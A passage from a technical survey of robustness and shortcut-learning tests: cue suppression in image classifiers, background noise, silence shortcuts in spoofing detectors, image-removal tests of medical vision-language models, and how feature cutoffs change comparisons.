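Burgert and colleagues suppressed features instead of putting them in conflict. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each. Shuffling the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid disrupts a picture's global shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, suppresses texture. Converting the picture to greyscale removes colour.

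Twenty people each saw every photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second. They then chose from an alphabetical list of category names, which avoids the problem with the icons, or answered "not clear". Twelve networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy (accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals) for people and four of the networks.

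| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffled tiles keep their texture, so shuffling should barely reduce the accuracy of a network that relies on texture alone. But the standard ResNet50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape.

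The shuffled pictures still contained a lot of signal, since people classified about 74% of them correctly (76% of their 96.9% accuracy on the originals). The ceiling for the shuffled pictures is therefore at least 74%, so shuffling removed at most 26 points of signal. The standard ResNet50 fell from 95.4% to 26%, a loss of 69 points, of which at least 43 must be new shortfall.

The true ceiling is probably higher, because people had so little time to look. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that process a picture only in small windows and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. With windows 33 pixels wide, slightly narrower than the tiles in the 6 × 6 grid, such a network had the right category among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Pieces of that size evidently contain most of the information needed to classify the whole picture.

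Human accuracy is still an imperfect reference. People have a lifetime of experience with partly hidden objects, so their success shows that the signal is present, but not that a network could learn to use it from ImageNet alone.

Burgert and colleagues also applied the method to other fields, without a human comparison. Removing colour reduced the accuracy of networks trained on most of the medical datasets, and suppressing texture reduced the accuracy of networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures. Burgert and colleagues interpret these results as differences in what the networks rely on. But the colour of a stained tissue sample can be diagnostic, and texture may distinguish a field from a housing estate. Any model might lose accuracy without them, so the results may reflect the tasks more than the networks.

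### Does modern training reduce reliance on local shape?

Two networks differed only in how they were trained. After local shuffling, the one with modern training retained 62% of its accuracy and the other retained 28%. Burgert and colleagues infer that modern training reduces reliance on local shape, but the modern network may instead be better at tolerating the distortion. Shuffling moves parts of the object, but it also adds ten straight seams to the picture, which can confuse a network because they are unfamiliar, just as a grey patch or another unfamiliar replacement value can. Modern training often includes deliberately damaged pictures, and Burgert and colleagues list as a limitation that shuffling resembles Cutout, a training technique that blanks out squares.

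The modern network retained more accuracy under all four alterations. If training had merely shifted its reliance from local shape to texture or colour, suppressing that other cue should have hurt it more than it hurt the standard network. The pattern in the table could come from a general tolerance of damaged pictures. It could also arise if the network had learned several overlapping cues, any of which could replace a missing one, and in that case it really would rely less on local shape.

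Retained accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations. Drawing the seams without moving the tiles would be a useful control. If the standard network failed on those pictures too, and the modern one did not, much of the difference between 28% and 62% would be due to tolerance of the seams. Burgert and colleagues also suppress shape by rotating each tile in place, but this does not separate the explanations because it creates the same seams.

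### Putting shape and texture damage on one scale

The perturbations also differed in strength, which weakens the comparison between cues. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling with a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of a picture's edge structure in place, while the bilateral filter left about half of its fine texture. The larger loss in performance after shuffling may partly reflect the stronger perturbation.

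Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and try to correct for it. They show that moving a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers the edge measurements, even though the picture's category remains obvious. Such measurements can show that a perturbation alters edges, but not how much category information it destroys.

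As a common scale they propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales, and find the combinations of these that best separate the 16 categories in the clean pictures. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Then

SDI = 1 − J(perturbed) / J(clean)

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as before, and an SDI of 1 means no separation is left.

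Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth warp that leaves no seams. They varied the strength of both and compared results at similar SDI. All five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

Much of this reversal seems to come from the new perturbations rather than from the matching. Before any matching, a ResNet50 already retained 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, at one representative strength of each perturbation. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the standard ResNet50 retained 80% under the bilateral filter and 28% under shuffling. The ranking of shape and texture can change with the choice of filter, so neither study supports a general statement about which cue matters more to CNNs.

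The SDI is also a doubtful substitute for the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues fit a simple model to separate the categories using only clean pictures, then apply it to perturbed ones, so the index depends on how well that model performs on unfamiliar inputs. A high SDI could mean that the information is gone, or that it survives in a form this model cannot use. With only 800 pictures and up to 512 dimensions, some of the separation in the clean data must also be due to chance, and almost any perturbation would weaken that part. The accuracy of a classifier retrained on each kind of perturbed picture would be a better scale, though it would take much more computation.

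### Why the two designs can disagree

Even with a perfect measure of damage, the designs could disagree. For example, a classifier might use texture whenever it can detect it and shape otherwise. It would classify by texture whenever the two cues conflicted, but if shape predicted the category equally well, erasing the texture would not lower its accuracy.

Cue conflict resembles reversing a cue, because the texture is still clear but indicates a different category from the shape. Suppression resembles removing it. Cue conflict is therefore the more relevant test if texture might become misleading after deployment, and suppression if texture might become hard to see, for example because a hospital buys a worse camera.

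The designs sometimes give consistent results. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on photographs while also training it to imitate a second network that had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they mostly capture edges. The first network classified by shape more often than an ordinary network when cues conflicted, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the researchers shuffled smaller tiles. It also tolerated fine-grained noise better, so the steeper drop cannot be due to a general weakness with damaged pictures. The combined results are better evidence that the network relies on shape than either test provides alone.

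A similar design with crossed cues works for text. Suppose that every training passage in one class is Spanish computer code and every passage in the other is English prose. Language and code predict the label equally well, so the training data don't determine how to classify Spanish prose or English code. In 2026 experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, sorted these crossed passages by language after fine-tuning. A single strength score for each of 37 text features predicted which feature the fine-tuned model would follow in 92% of 663 pairs. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn another feature that accompanies lies in its training data.

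### Noise on the object or on its background

An object and its background are easier to perturb separately than shape and texture, which occupy the same pixels, but someone must first outline the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. They added random noise to either the object (the foreground) or the background, at seven strengths, and measured the accuracy of many networks. They had fitted a new final layer to each network, and all the networks scored above 90% on clean pictures.

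Some networks withstand any noise better than others, which makes the raw accuracy gaps hard to compare. Moayeri and colleagues therefore calculate relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Here b is the accuracy with noise in the background, f is the accuracy with noise on the object, and m is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between b and f for a given m. Each accuracy differs from m by half the gap, and neither can be below 0 or above 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2m or 2(1 − m). RFS therefore ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background.

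Suppose a network scores 0.80 with background noise and 0.60 with foreground noise. The mean is 0.70, so RFS is 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. A second network scores 0.95 and 0.85. Its mean is 0.90, so its RFS is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. The second network has the higher relative sensitivity even though moving the noise from the background to the object lowers its accuracy by half as much. Near perfect accuracy, even a one-point gap can produce a high RFS. A network that scores 1.00 and 0.99 has the maximum RFS of 1. RFS is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies used to compute it.

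ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS of all the groups, far below that of standard ResNets. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Moayeri and colleagues found the result surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such attacks. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference.

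All the networks received the same kinds of noisy pictures, so loss of signal cannot explain the differences between them. A low RFS could mean that the network uses the background more, or that adversarial training made it unusually tolerant of noise on objects. A second test supports the first explanation. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey and left the objects intact, adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

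They then fitted a new final layer to each network using the pictures with grey backgrounds. Only the transformers reached high accuracy without a loss. This shows that the objects alone contain enough information, so the ResNets' losses are mostly shortfall. The ResNets may still have learned to recognise the objects, because the unfamiliar grey areas could have disrupted their fixed layers.

The choice of test affects whether adversarial training looks beneficial. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of training methods, adversarially trained ResNets had a stronger shape preference than the baseline on the conflicting pictures, which many researchers would count as an improvement. In the noise test, networks of the same kind seem to depend more on the background. Grad-CAM heat maps did not reveal this, because they overlapped with the objects' outlines to a similar degree in networks with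 very different RFS.

### Silence as a shortcut in fake-speech detection

Sound offers a cleaner way to perturb one feature at a time. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, studied detectors that distinguish recordings of real people from synthetic speech. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The source of a recording, M, is either a human vocal tract or a speech synthesiser, and it determines the label. M also leaves two kinds of trace in the sound:

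- Z stands for artefacts inherent in synthesis, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound waves.
- C_d stands for side effects of how a particular system prepares its clips, such as the length of the silence before the first word.

Phone lines and audio compression, C_i, also change the sound, but M does not affect them. They can distort real and fake speech alike.

Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut dependency on C_d if C_d is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on C_d even among recordings with the same Z. They reserve the term "domain shift" for a change in outside factors such as C_i, for example when more of the test clips come from phone calls. They expect such a change to harm almost any detector, whatever it has learned.

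The data can show whether the first condition holds. Rubio and colleagues used ASVspoof, a series of public datasets for this task. In both the training and test data of the 2019 edition, the amount of silence differed strongly between real and fake clips. The difference nearly vanished in the test data of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silences.

Testing the second condition requires changing C_d while leaving Z audible. Adding silence before or after the speech does this, because the traces of synthesis lie in the speech itself. Filtering the speech is a more ambiguous test, because removing all frequencies below 2 kHz might disturb a shortcut but also removes much of the voice, along with any traces of synthesis there. When the team filtered both real and fake clips this way, every detector got worse, which they attribute to the loss of legitimate evidence.

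The experiment may confound the effect of silence with the loss of speech. The detectors take about four seconds of sound, and the team added four seconds of silence. If they did so before cutting the clips to length, silence at the start would have pushed out nearly all of the speech. Adding silence at the end is a safer test because it leaves the opening seconds in place. This also greatly worsened the most affected detector's performance, though somewhat less than adding silence at the start.

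### When the clean error is close to zero

Rubio and colleagues measure the harm with a detection cost, which combines missed fakes and false alarms. They choose each detector's decision threshold on clean data, keep it fixed, and calculate

relative degradation = (cost after perturbation − clean cost) / clean cost

The table gives their results for silence at the start of the fake clips in the 2019 test data. The last two columns can be derived from the first two. RawBoost adds artificial noise to training clips, and "varied" training adds other changes, including the trimming of silences. Each detector has a front end pretrained on a large collection of speech. The team froze the front end in one detector and trained it further in the others.

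| Detector | Clean cost | Relative degradation | Cost with silence | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, 2019 data | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RawBoost, 2019 data, frozen front end | 0.109 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Varied, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RawBoost, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Varied, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

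The first two detectors end up with almost the same cost, although their relative degradations are 64 and 1.4. The first ratio is so large mainly because the clean cost is tiny. It is also imprecise, because a cost printed as 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which puts the rise between 0.22 and 0.29.

The first detector clearly depends on silence. Its cost rises by a similar amount whether the team adds silence to only the fake clips or to all clips, so nearly all the new errors are fakes it accepts as real. Each detector's clean cost is constant, so the ratios correctly rank perturbations within a detector. For this detector, adding silence does more harm than any of the noise or filtering tests.

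Comparisons between detectors are less reliable. Rubio and colleagues conclude that varied training stops detectors from relying on the silence shortcut. The detector trained this way on the 2019 data has a relative degradation less than 1% of the first detector's, but its cost rises about 40% as much. Its cost also rises about as much as that of the RawBoost detector with the additional data, whose relative degradation is more than 30 times higher. Only the last detector in the table got no worse when the team added silence.

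Ratios can even reverse a ranking. When the team removed the frequencies below 2 kHz from all clips, the relative degradation was 33 for the first detector, 16 for the one with the frozen front end and 8 for varied training on the 2019 data. The corresponding rises in cost were about 0.13, 1.74 and 1.63, so the detector with the worst ratio had by far the smallest rise, possibly because it could still use the silences, which the filter does not change.

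The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. The first detector's relative degradation from silence at the start fell by 99%, from 64 on the 2019 data to 0.57 on the 2021 test data. Rubio and colleagues attribute the drop to the way the 2021 dataset's organisers had removed silence from the real clips. But the increase in cost from silence fell by only about a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. The ratio fell much further because the detector's clean cost on the 2021 data was already 0.302.

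The absolute rise is also biased, because a detector that already makes many errors has fewer correct answers to lose. Comparing detectors fairly requires the cost both before and after the perturbation. Rubio and colleagues themselves warn about near-zero denominators, and they publish the clean costs needed for these recalculations.

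## Removing the image from visual questions

When a perturbation removes something the task is meant to require, the warning sign is steady accuracy, rather than the large fall that was the warning sign in the tests of image and sound classifiers. Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and developers often test them on medical questions that come with an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. If a model scores nearly as well without the picture, either it makes little use of pictures or the questions do not need them. Similarly, in the three-cue example, model S stayed at 80% without core cue c because it had never used c.

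*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a case in which InternVL3-38B, an open model released in 2025, had to name the structure from which a large mass was growing. The model answered "pituitary gland" whether it received the right scan, an unrelated picture or a blank image. The text alone was enough to produce this answer, although the right scan may still have influenced the model when it was included.

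### The 2025 stress tests

In the Microsoft study *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions that two medical journals publish for their readers: 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. A typical question in this subset reads only "What is the diagnosis?" and lists five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

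The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the image, for models that were current in 2025.

| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
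| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o lost only one point on the JAMA questions. Gu and colleagues write that this could mean robustness to missing input or limited reliance on the image. It could also mean that GPT-4o reads the image but the image mostly repeats the case description. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points on NEJM, so its small loss on JAMA is probably due more to the questions than to the model. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study also judged JAMA's questions mostly solvable from the text.

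The 175 questions are a better test because the case description should not help. GPT-5 still got 66 right without the image, while guessing would get about 35, so something in the wording or the options must point to the answer. But the image raised GPT-5's score by almost 29 points, so this result is not evidence that GPT-5 ignores images.

### When a model refuses to answer

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from random guessing, because it often refused to answer without the image and the scoring counted refusals as errors. The figure therefore measures how readily GPT-4o guesses and is almost no evidence of how much it could have inferred from the text. Refusals may also account for much of its drop on the full NEJM set.

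Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score that treats refusals inconsistently. On the full NEJM and JAMA sets, the score penalises any accuracy lost when the image is removed, so a model that refuses to answer without it looks fragile. On the 175 questions, the score penalises only accuracy above 20%, so GPT-4o gets a perfect mark for refusing.

An empty reply is not necessarily a refusal either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 4,751 questions with and without images, and counted answers, explicit refusals and empty replies separately. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without an image, but also for 38% of those with one. Its output limit of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) may be partly responsible. Restricting the comparison to questions with a usable reply in both conditions left 805 for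 GPT-5.5, and these are unlikely to be typical.

A model's behavior without an image also depends on what it receives instead. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers. Given random noise instead, both models answered "no" whenever they answered, so they kept only the correct answers that were "no". For Qwen3-VL-32B, that was at most 41%. Noise contains no more information about the patient than a missing image does, so the difference comes from the model's default answers.

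### Substituting another image

In another test, Gu and colleagues avoided the problem of missing input by replacing the image. They took 40 NEJM questions and swapped each image for one showing a condition named in a wrong option, which made that option correct. The question and the options stayed the same. They found the new images through an image search and checked by hand that each matched its label.

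This is closer to reversing a cue than to removing it. The image is still informative, but it now supports a different answer, so a model that answers from the text or from memory will be wrong. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting what they see. The scores are also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If its answers did not depend on the image, its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%, because no single answer is correct for both versions of a question. They add up to 135%. Gemini's add up to 128% and o4-mini's to 109%, so those models must also have used the images on at least some questions. GPT-4o's add up to only 78%, so it may or may not have used them.

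The size of the fall is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be less clear or more ambiguous than the originals, which would also lower the highest accuracy a model could reach. This seems to have happened in one of their examples. The original image showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When they replaced it with an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder. A model that ignored the image would have repeated the original answer, and the shared error suggests that the new image was misleading or hard to read. Having clinicians answer the altered questions would have given an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy.

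As a control, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's, once with the same label for the finding being asked about and once with the opposite label. If answers change only because the picture is different, they should change equally often in both cases. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 26% when it was the same. The difference of about 23 points measures how much its answers depend on the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14% respectively, so its answers depended on the picture but hardly at all on the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed.

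### The Mirage study and instructions to guess

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) extended the removal test to six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. Without images, they kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

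These percentages are ratios of accuracy without images to accuracy with them, and both scores include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 52.5%. Guessing inflates the ratio more on yes-or-no questions, where a coin flip would score 71% as high as a model with 70% accuracy.

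The prompts may also have raised the scores without images. They named the benchmark and, for the multiple-choice sets, required the model to select an answer. In a separate check, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. They suggest that when a model assumes an image exists, it describes an imaginary one and draws on patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. They may be right, but the new instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write down the reason for its answer, which might also have affected its accuracy.

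Whatever the mechanism, accuracy without images is a lower bound on how much the text reveals, so the higher of two such accuracies gives the tighter bound. Researchers who ask a model to guess, as some do when filtering out questions answerable without images, will therefore tend to underestimate how much the text reveals.

Images improve scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Ahmed and colleagues averaged scores across five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On MedXpertQA-MM, the average was 41% without images and 43% with them. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it rose from 12% to 89%, so the same models can evidently read images when the questions require it.

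Ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring images when the text is enough. Ahmed and colleagues show that, for the standard training loss,

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, V the image, Q the question, and I the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and a model that ignores the image is close to optimal. This explains how a model could come to ignore the image, but it doesn't show whether a particular model does.

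### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a reference model that cannot process images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On unseen test questions, the model beat all the frontier models they compared, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

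The text-only model's accuracy estimates how well the questions can be answered without the images. The model can use only the question, the answer options and patterns it learned from the training questions, so the highest accuracy possible from text alone is at least as high as its score. The radiologists had not practiced on 100,000 questions in the same style, so comparing their scores with the model's does not measure skill at reading X-rays.

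The experiment cannot show how GPT-5.1 or any other model answers when it sees the X-ray. The text-only model, like any retrained model, may use clues that existing models ignore. Models without this training did use some of the signal. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the five models averaged 61% on ReXVQA without the images and 74% with them. But a clue that a model uses when the image is missing may have little influence when the image is there.

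Lotfinia and colleagues' results show how misleading such a comparison can be. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives only the question, scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present. It beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points, although the swaps had shown that Gemma's answers change with the X-ray. The text-only model scored higher because it answers "yes" to almost every such question. On questions whose answer depends on the X-ray, Gemma was 10.4 points ahead in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases.

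### Clinical inference, memory or question writing

Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the productive cough and fever that often accompany it, which they call shortcut learning. But a doctor would use those symptoms too, and their link to pneumonia should hold at other hospitals. The symptoms are core features for diagnosis, even though they make a test of whether a model can read X-rays less valid. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedQA-MM* that each question has to be judged separately, since a patient's age may be essential evidence in one case and an unintended giveaway in another.

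If the clinicians were right that the text of the 175 NEJM questions contains no clues, legitimate inference cannot easily explain the models' scores without images. The journal's questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To test for memorised answer positions, Gu and colleagues shuffled the options. GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and o4-mini's did not change. Memorised positions can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

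Replacing the distractors had a larger effect. When all four came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to exactly 20%. With the image it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become implausible. Without the image, the models evidently need the original distractors to identify the correct answer, either because they remember the complete set of options or because the way people choose distractors gives the answer away. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

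Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that the way questions are written affects scores. They trained a program to pick the answer from the options alone, plus details such as which dataset the question came from. It was right on 51.7% of the JAMA questions, where guessing would give 25%, but did only slightly better than chance on the NEJM questions. JAMA scores may hold up without images partly because the options contain clues to the answer, and not only because the case descriptions are informative.

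They also edited questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations then fell by 6.6 points over 306 questions. Models chose the edited distractor 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones slightly less often. If the questions had only become harder, one would expect the extra errors to spread over all the distractors. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the edits, and a longer distractor may also be more convincing, so these figures may overstate the effect of length.

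The text-only radiology model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Alibaba's Qwen team released the underlying language model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, and Asadi and colleagues did not fine-tune on the test questions. The model must have learned general patterns, but these could be habits of the question writers or real regularities, such as which findings tend to occur together. The distinction matters under distribution shift because the habits disappear when someone else writes the questions. Testing the model on new questions about the same X-rays, written by different people, would help distinguish the two.

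### Erasing only the finding in late-2026 models

The newest models may notice too easily when the whole image is removed. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models in late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the team replaced 183 images with a plain grey one, no model reported the finding, and all asked for a better image. The prompt offered that option, whereas Asadi and colleagues' prompts often demanded an answer, so the difference may not be due to the models being newer.

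The team then erased only the lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used software to fill the gap with imitated surrounding tissue. The models had been right on 83% to 89% of the images with the lesion intact. They still reported the finding on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 219 edited images.

To check whether the models were reacting to the editing itself, the team filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

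evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

where "denied" means that the model says the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. GPT-6 Astra denied the finding on 41% of the erased images and about 10% of the controls, a gap of 0.31. A model that ignored the image would have a gap of zero. The nine models ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, so all of them used the lesion to some extent.

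Some of the persistent answers may have been correct. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the other 20, which they judged free of the finding, the models still reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Incomplete erasure therefore does not explain the whole effect, though 20 images is a small sample. The wording of the question also contributed, since the models reported erased polyps about twice as often when asked about any abnormality as when asked about a polyp. A "yes" to the broader question may be right if the image shows a different abnormality.

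Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and had a gap of 0.76, far better than any of the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. It did no better on these than the model they had started from.

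## How cutoffs for informative features change comparisons

Every test described so far used an informativeness cutoff, a rule for choosing which features to perturb or which test questions to count. Changing the cutoff can change which model looks most robust, even if the models, the data and the type of perturbation stay the same.

Most cutoffs take one of these forms:

- a minimum importance score, for example perturbing every feature worth at least 10 points of accuracy
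- the top k, meaning the k features with the highest scores
- a significance test, which admits every feature whose effect on the model's loss is too consistent to be a fluke
- a fixed share of the inputs, such as the 10% of pixels that a heat map ranks highest
- a filter on test questions, which drops those that a model can answer without the image, or those it could not answer to begin with

Researchers can apply the rule to each model's own scores, which gives every model a separate list of features, or use one shared list for all models. Separate lists test each model on the features it depends on most. With a shared list, all models get the same altered inputs and so have the same accuracy ceiling.

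### Separate and shared lists in the three-cue example

Shuffling gave importance scores of 12.8 points for c and 7.8 each for d and s in model M. The score for c in model A was 40, and the score for s in model S was 30. The table shows each model's accuracy after coin flips replace the cues on its list, which is shown in brackets.

| Cues removed | M | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists, cutoff 35 points | 92.8% (none) | 50% (c) | 80% (none) |
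| Separate lists, cutoff 20 points | 92.8% (none) | 50% (c) | 50% (s) |
| Separate lists, cutoff 10 points | 80% (c) | 50% (c) | 50% (s) |
| Separate lists, cutoff 5 points | 50% (c, d, s) | 50% (c) | 50% (s) |
| Shared list of c | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Shared list of s | 85% | 90% | 50% |

At a cutoff of 10 points, M loses only c and keeps 80%, while A and S fall to 50%, so M looks far more robust. At 5 points, M loses all three cues and also falls to 50%. At 35 points, only A loses a cue, and it ends up 30 points behind S, which is the worst model on the original data.

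The models tie at 50% for different reasons. With all three cues gone, the ceiling is 50%, so M's entire fall comes from lost signal. A and S, as before, do not use cues that could still give them 80% and 90%, respectively. M reaches the ceiling for its own altered inputs whether the cutoff is 10 or 5 points.

Some effects of the cutoff remain even after subtracting the ceiling. A top-two rule would have to break the tie between d and s arbitrarily. If it picked d along with c, M would score 65%, although following s would give 80%.

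If the shared list contains only c, M and S tie at 80% and A falls to 50%, whereas A leads if the list contains only s. All the models receive the same inputs in both comparisons, but listing c penalises reliance on a core cue. Someone worried about shortcuts should therefore list the suspected shortcuts, which are not necessarily the most informative features.

A cutoff in points also means little unless the reader knows which type of score it applies to. Refitting the best model gave 12.8 points for c and 2.8 for each of the other two cues, so a 10-point cutoff selects only c. The Shapley values for the same data were 20.9, 10.9 and 10.9, so the same cutoff selects all three cues.

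### Why models that spread their reliance gain from high cutoffs

M does well at a cutoff of 10 points because no single cue other than c matters much to it. If a model uses more cues, the test may not perturb any of them. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of nine independent cues, each right 80% of the time. It is right on 98% of inputs, and shuffling any one cue lowers its accuracy by only 1.4 points. At a cutoff of 5 points, its list of informative features is empty, so nothing is perturbed and its accuracy stays at 98%. It looks perfectly robust even if all nine cues are shortcuts.

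The individual scores are correct, and the model is safe if its cues fail one at a time. But if all nine depend on the same brand of scanner, they could fail together at a hospital that buys another brand, and accuracy would drop to 50%. At a cutoff of 1 point, all nine cues go on the list, and the model has the largest fall in accuracy of any model in this section.

Testing groups of features is a partial remedy. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, studied models that predict the severity of eye disease from 547 segments of a herpes virus's genome. They shuffled segments both individually and in groups of neighbours. In the model for inflamed eyelids, six groups had a significant effect even though no smaller group or single segment within them did. For the nine-cue model, shuffling all the cues from one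 scanner together would reveal the dependence.

### How stable the lists are

Lee and colleagues used a significance test as their cutoff, so the number of features that pass depends on the amount of test data. In their simulations, the test found 72% of the truly important features and groups with 32 test cases and 97.5% with 16,384. Two teams could therefore perturb different features of the same model because one has more data, and that team would probably report the larger fall in performance. With enough cases, even a cue worth 1.4 points is significant. The number also depends on the correction for multiple testing, which cut the significant features and groups for the eyelid model from 242 to 107.

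How well models agree on their top k features can depend heavily on k. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models on 96 experiments in which an electric field draws a polymer solution into thin fibres. The models predicted the fibres' diameter from four experimental settings. All of them ranked the solution's concentration first, so agreement on the top feature was 1.000, but agreement on the top three was 0.778.

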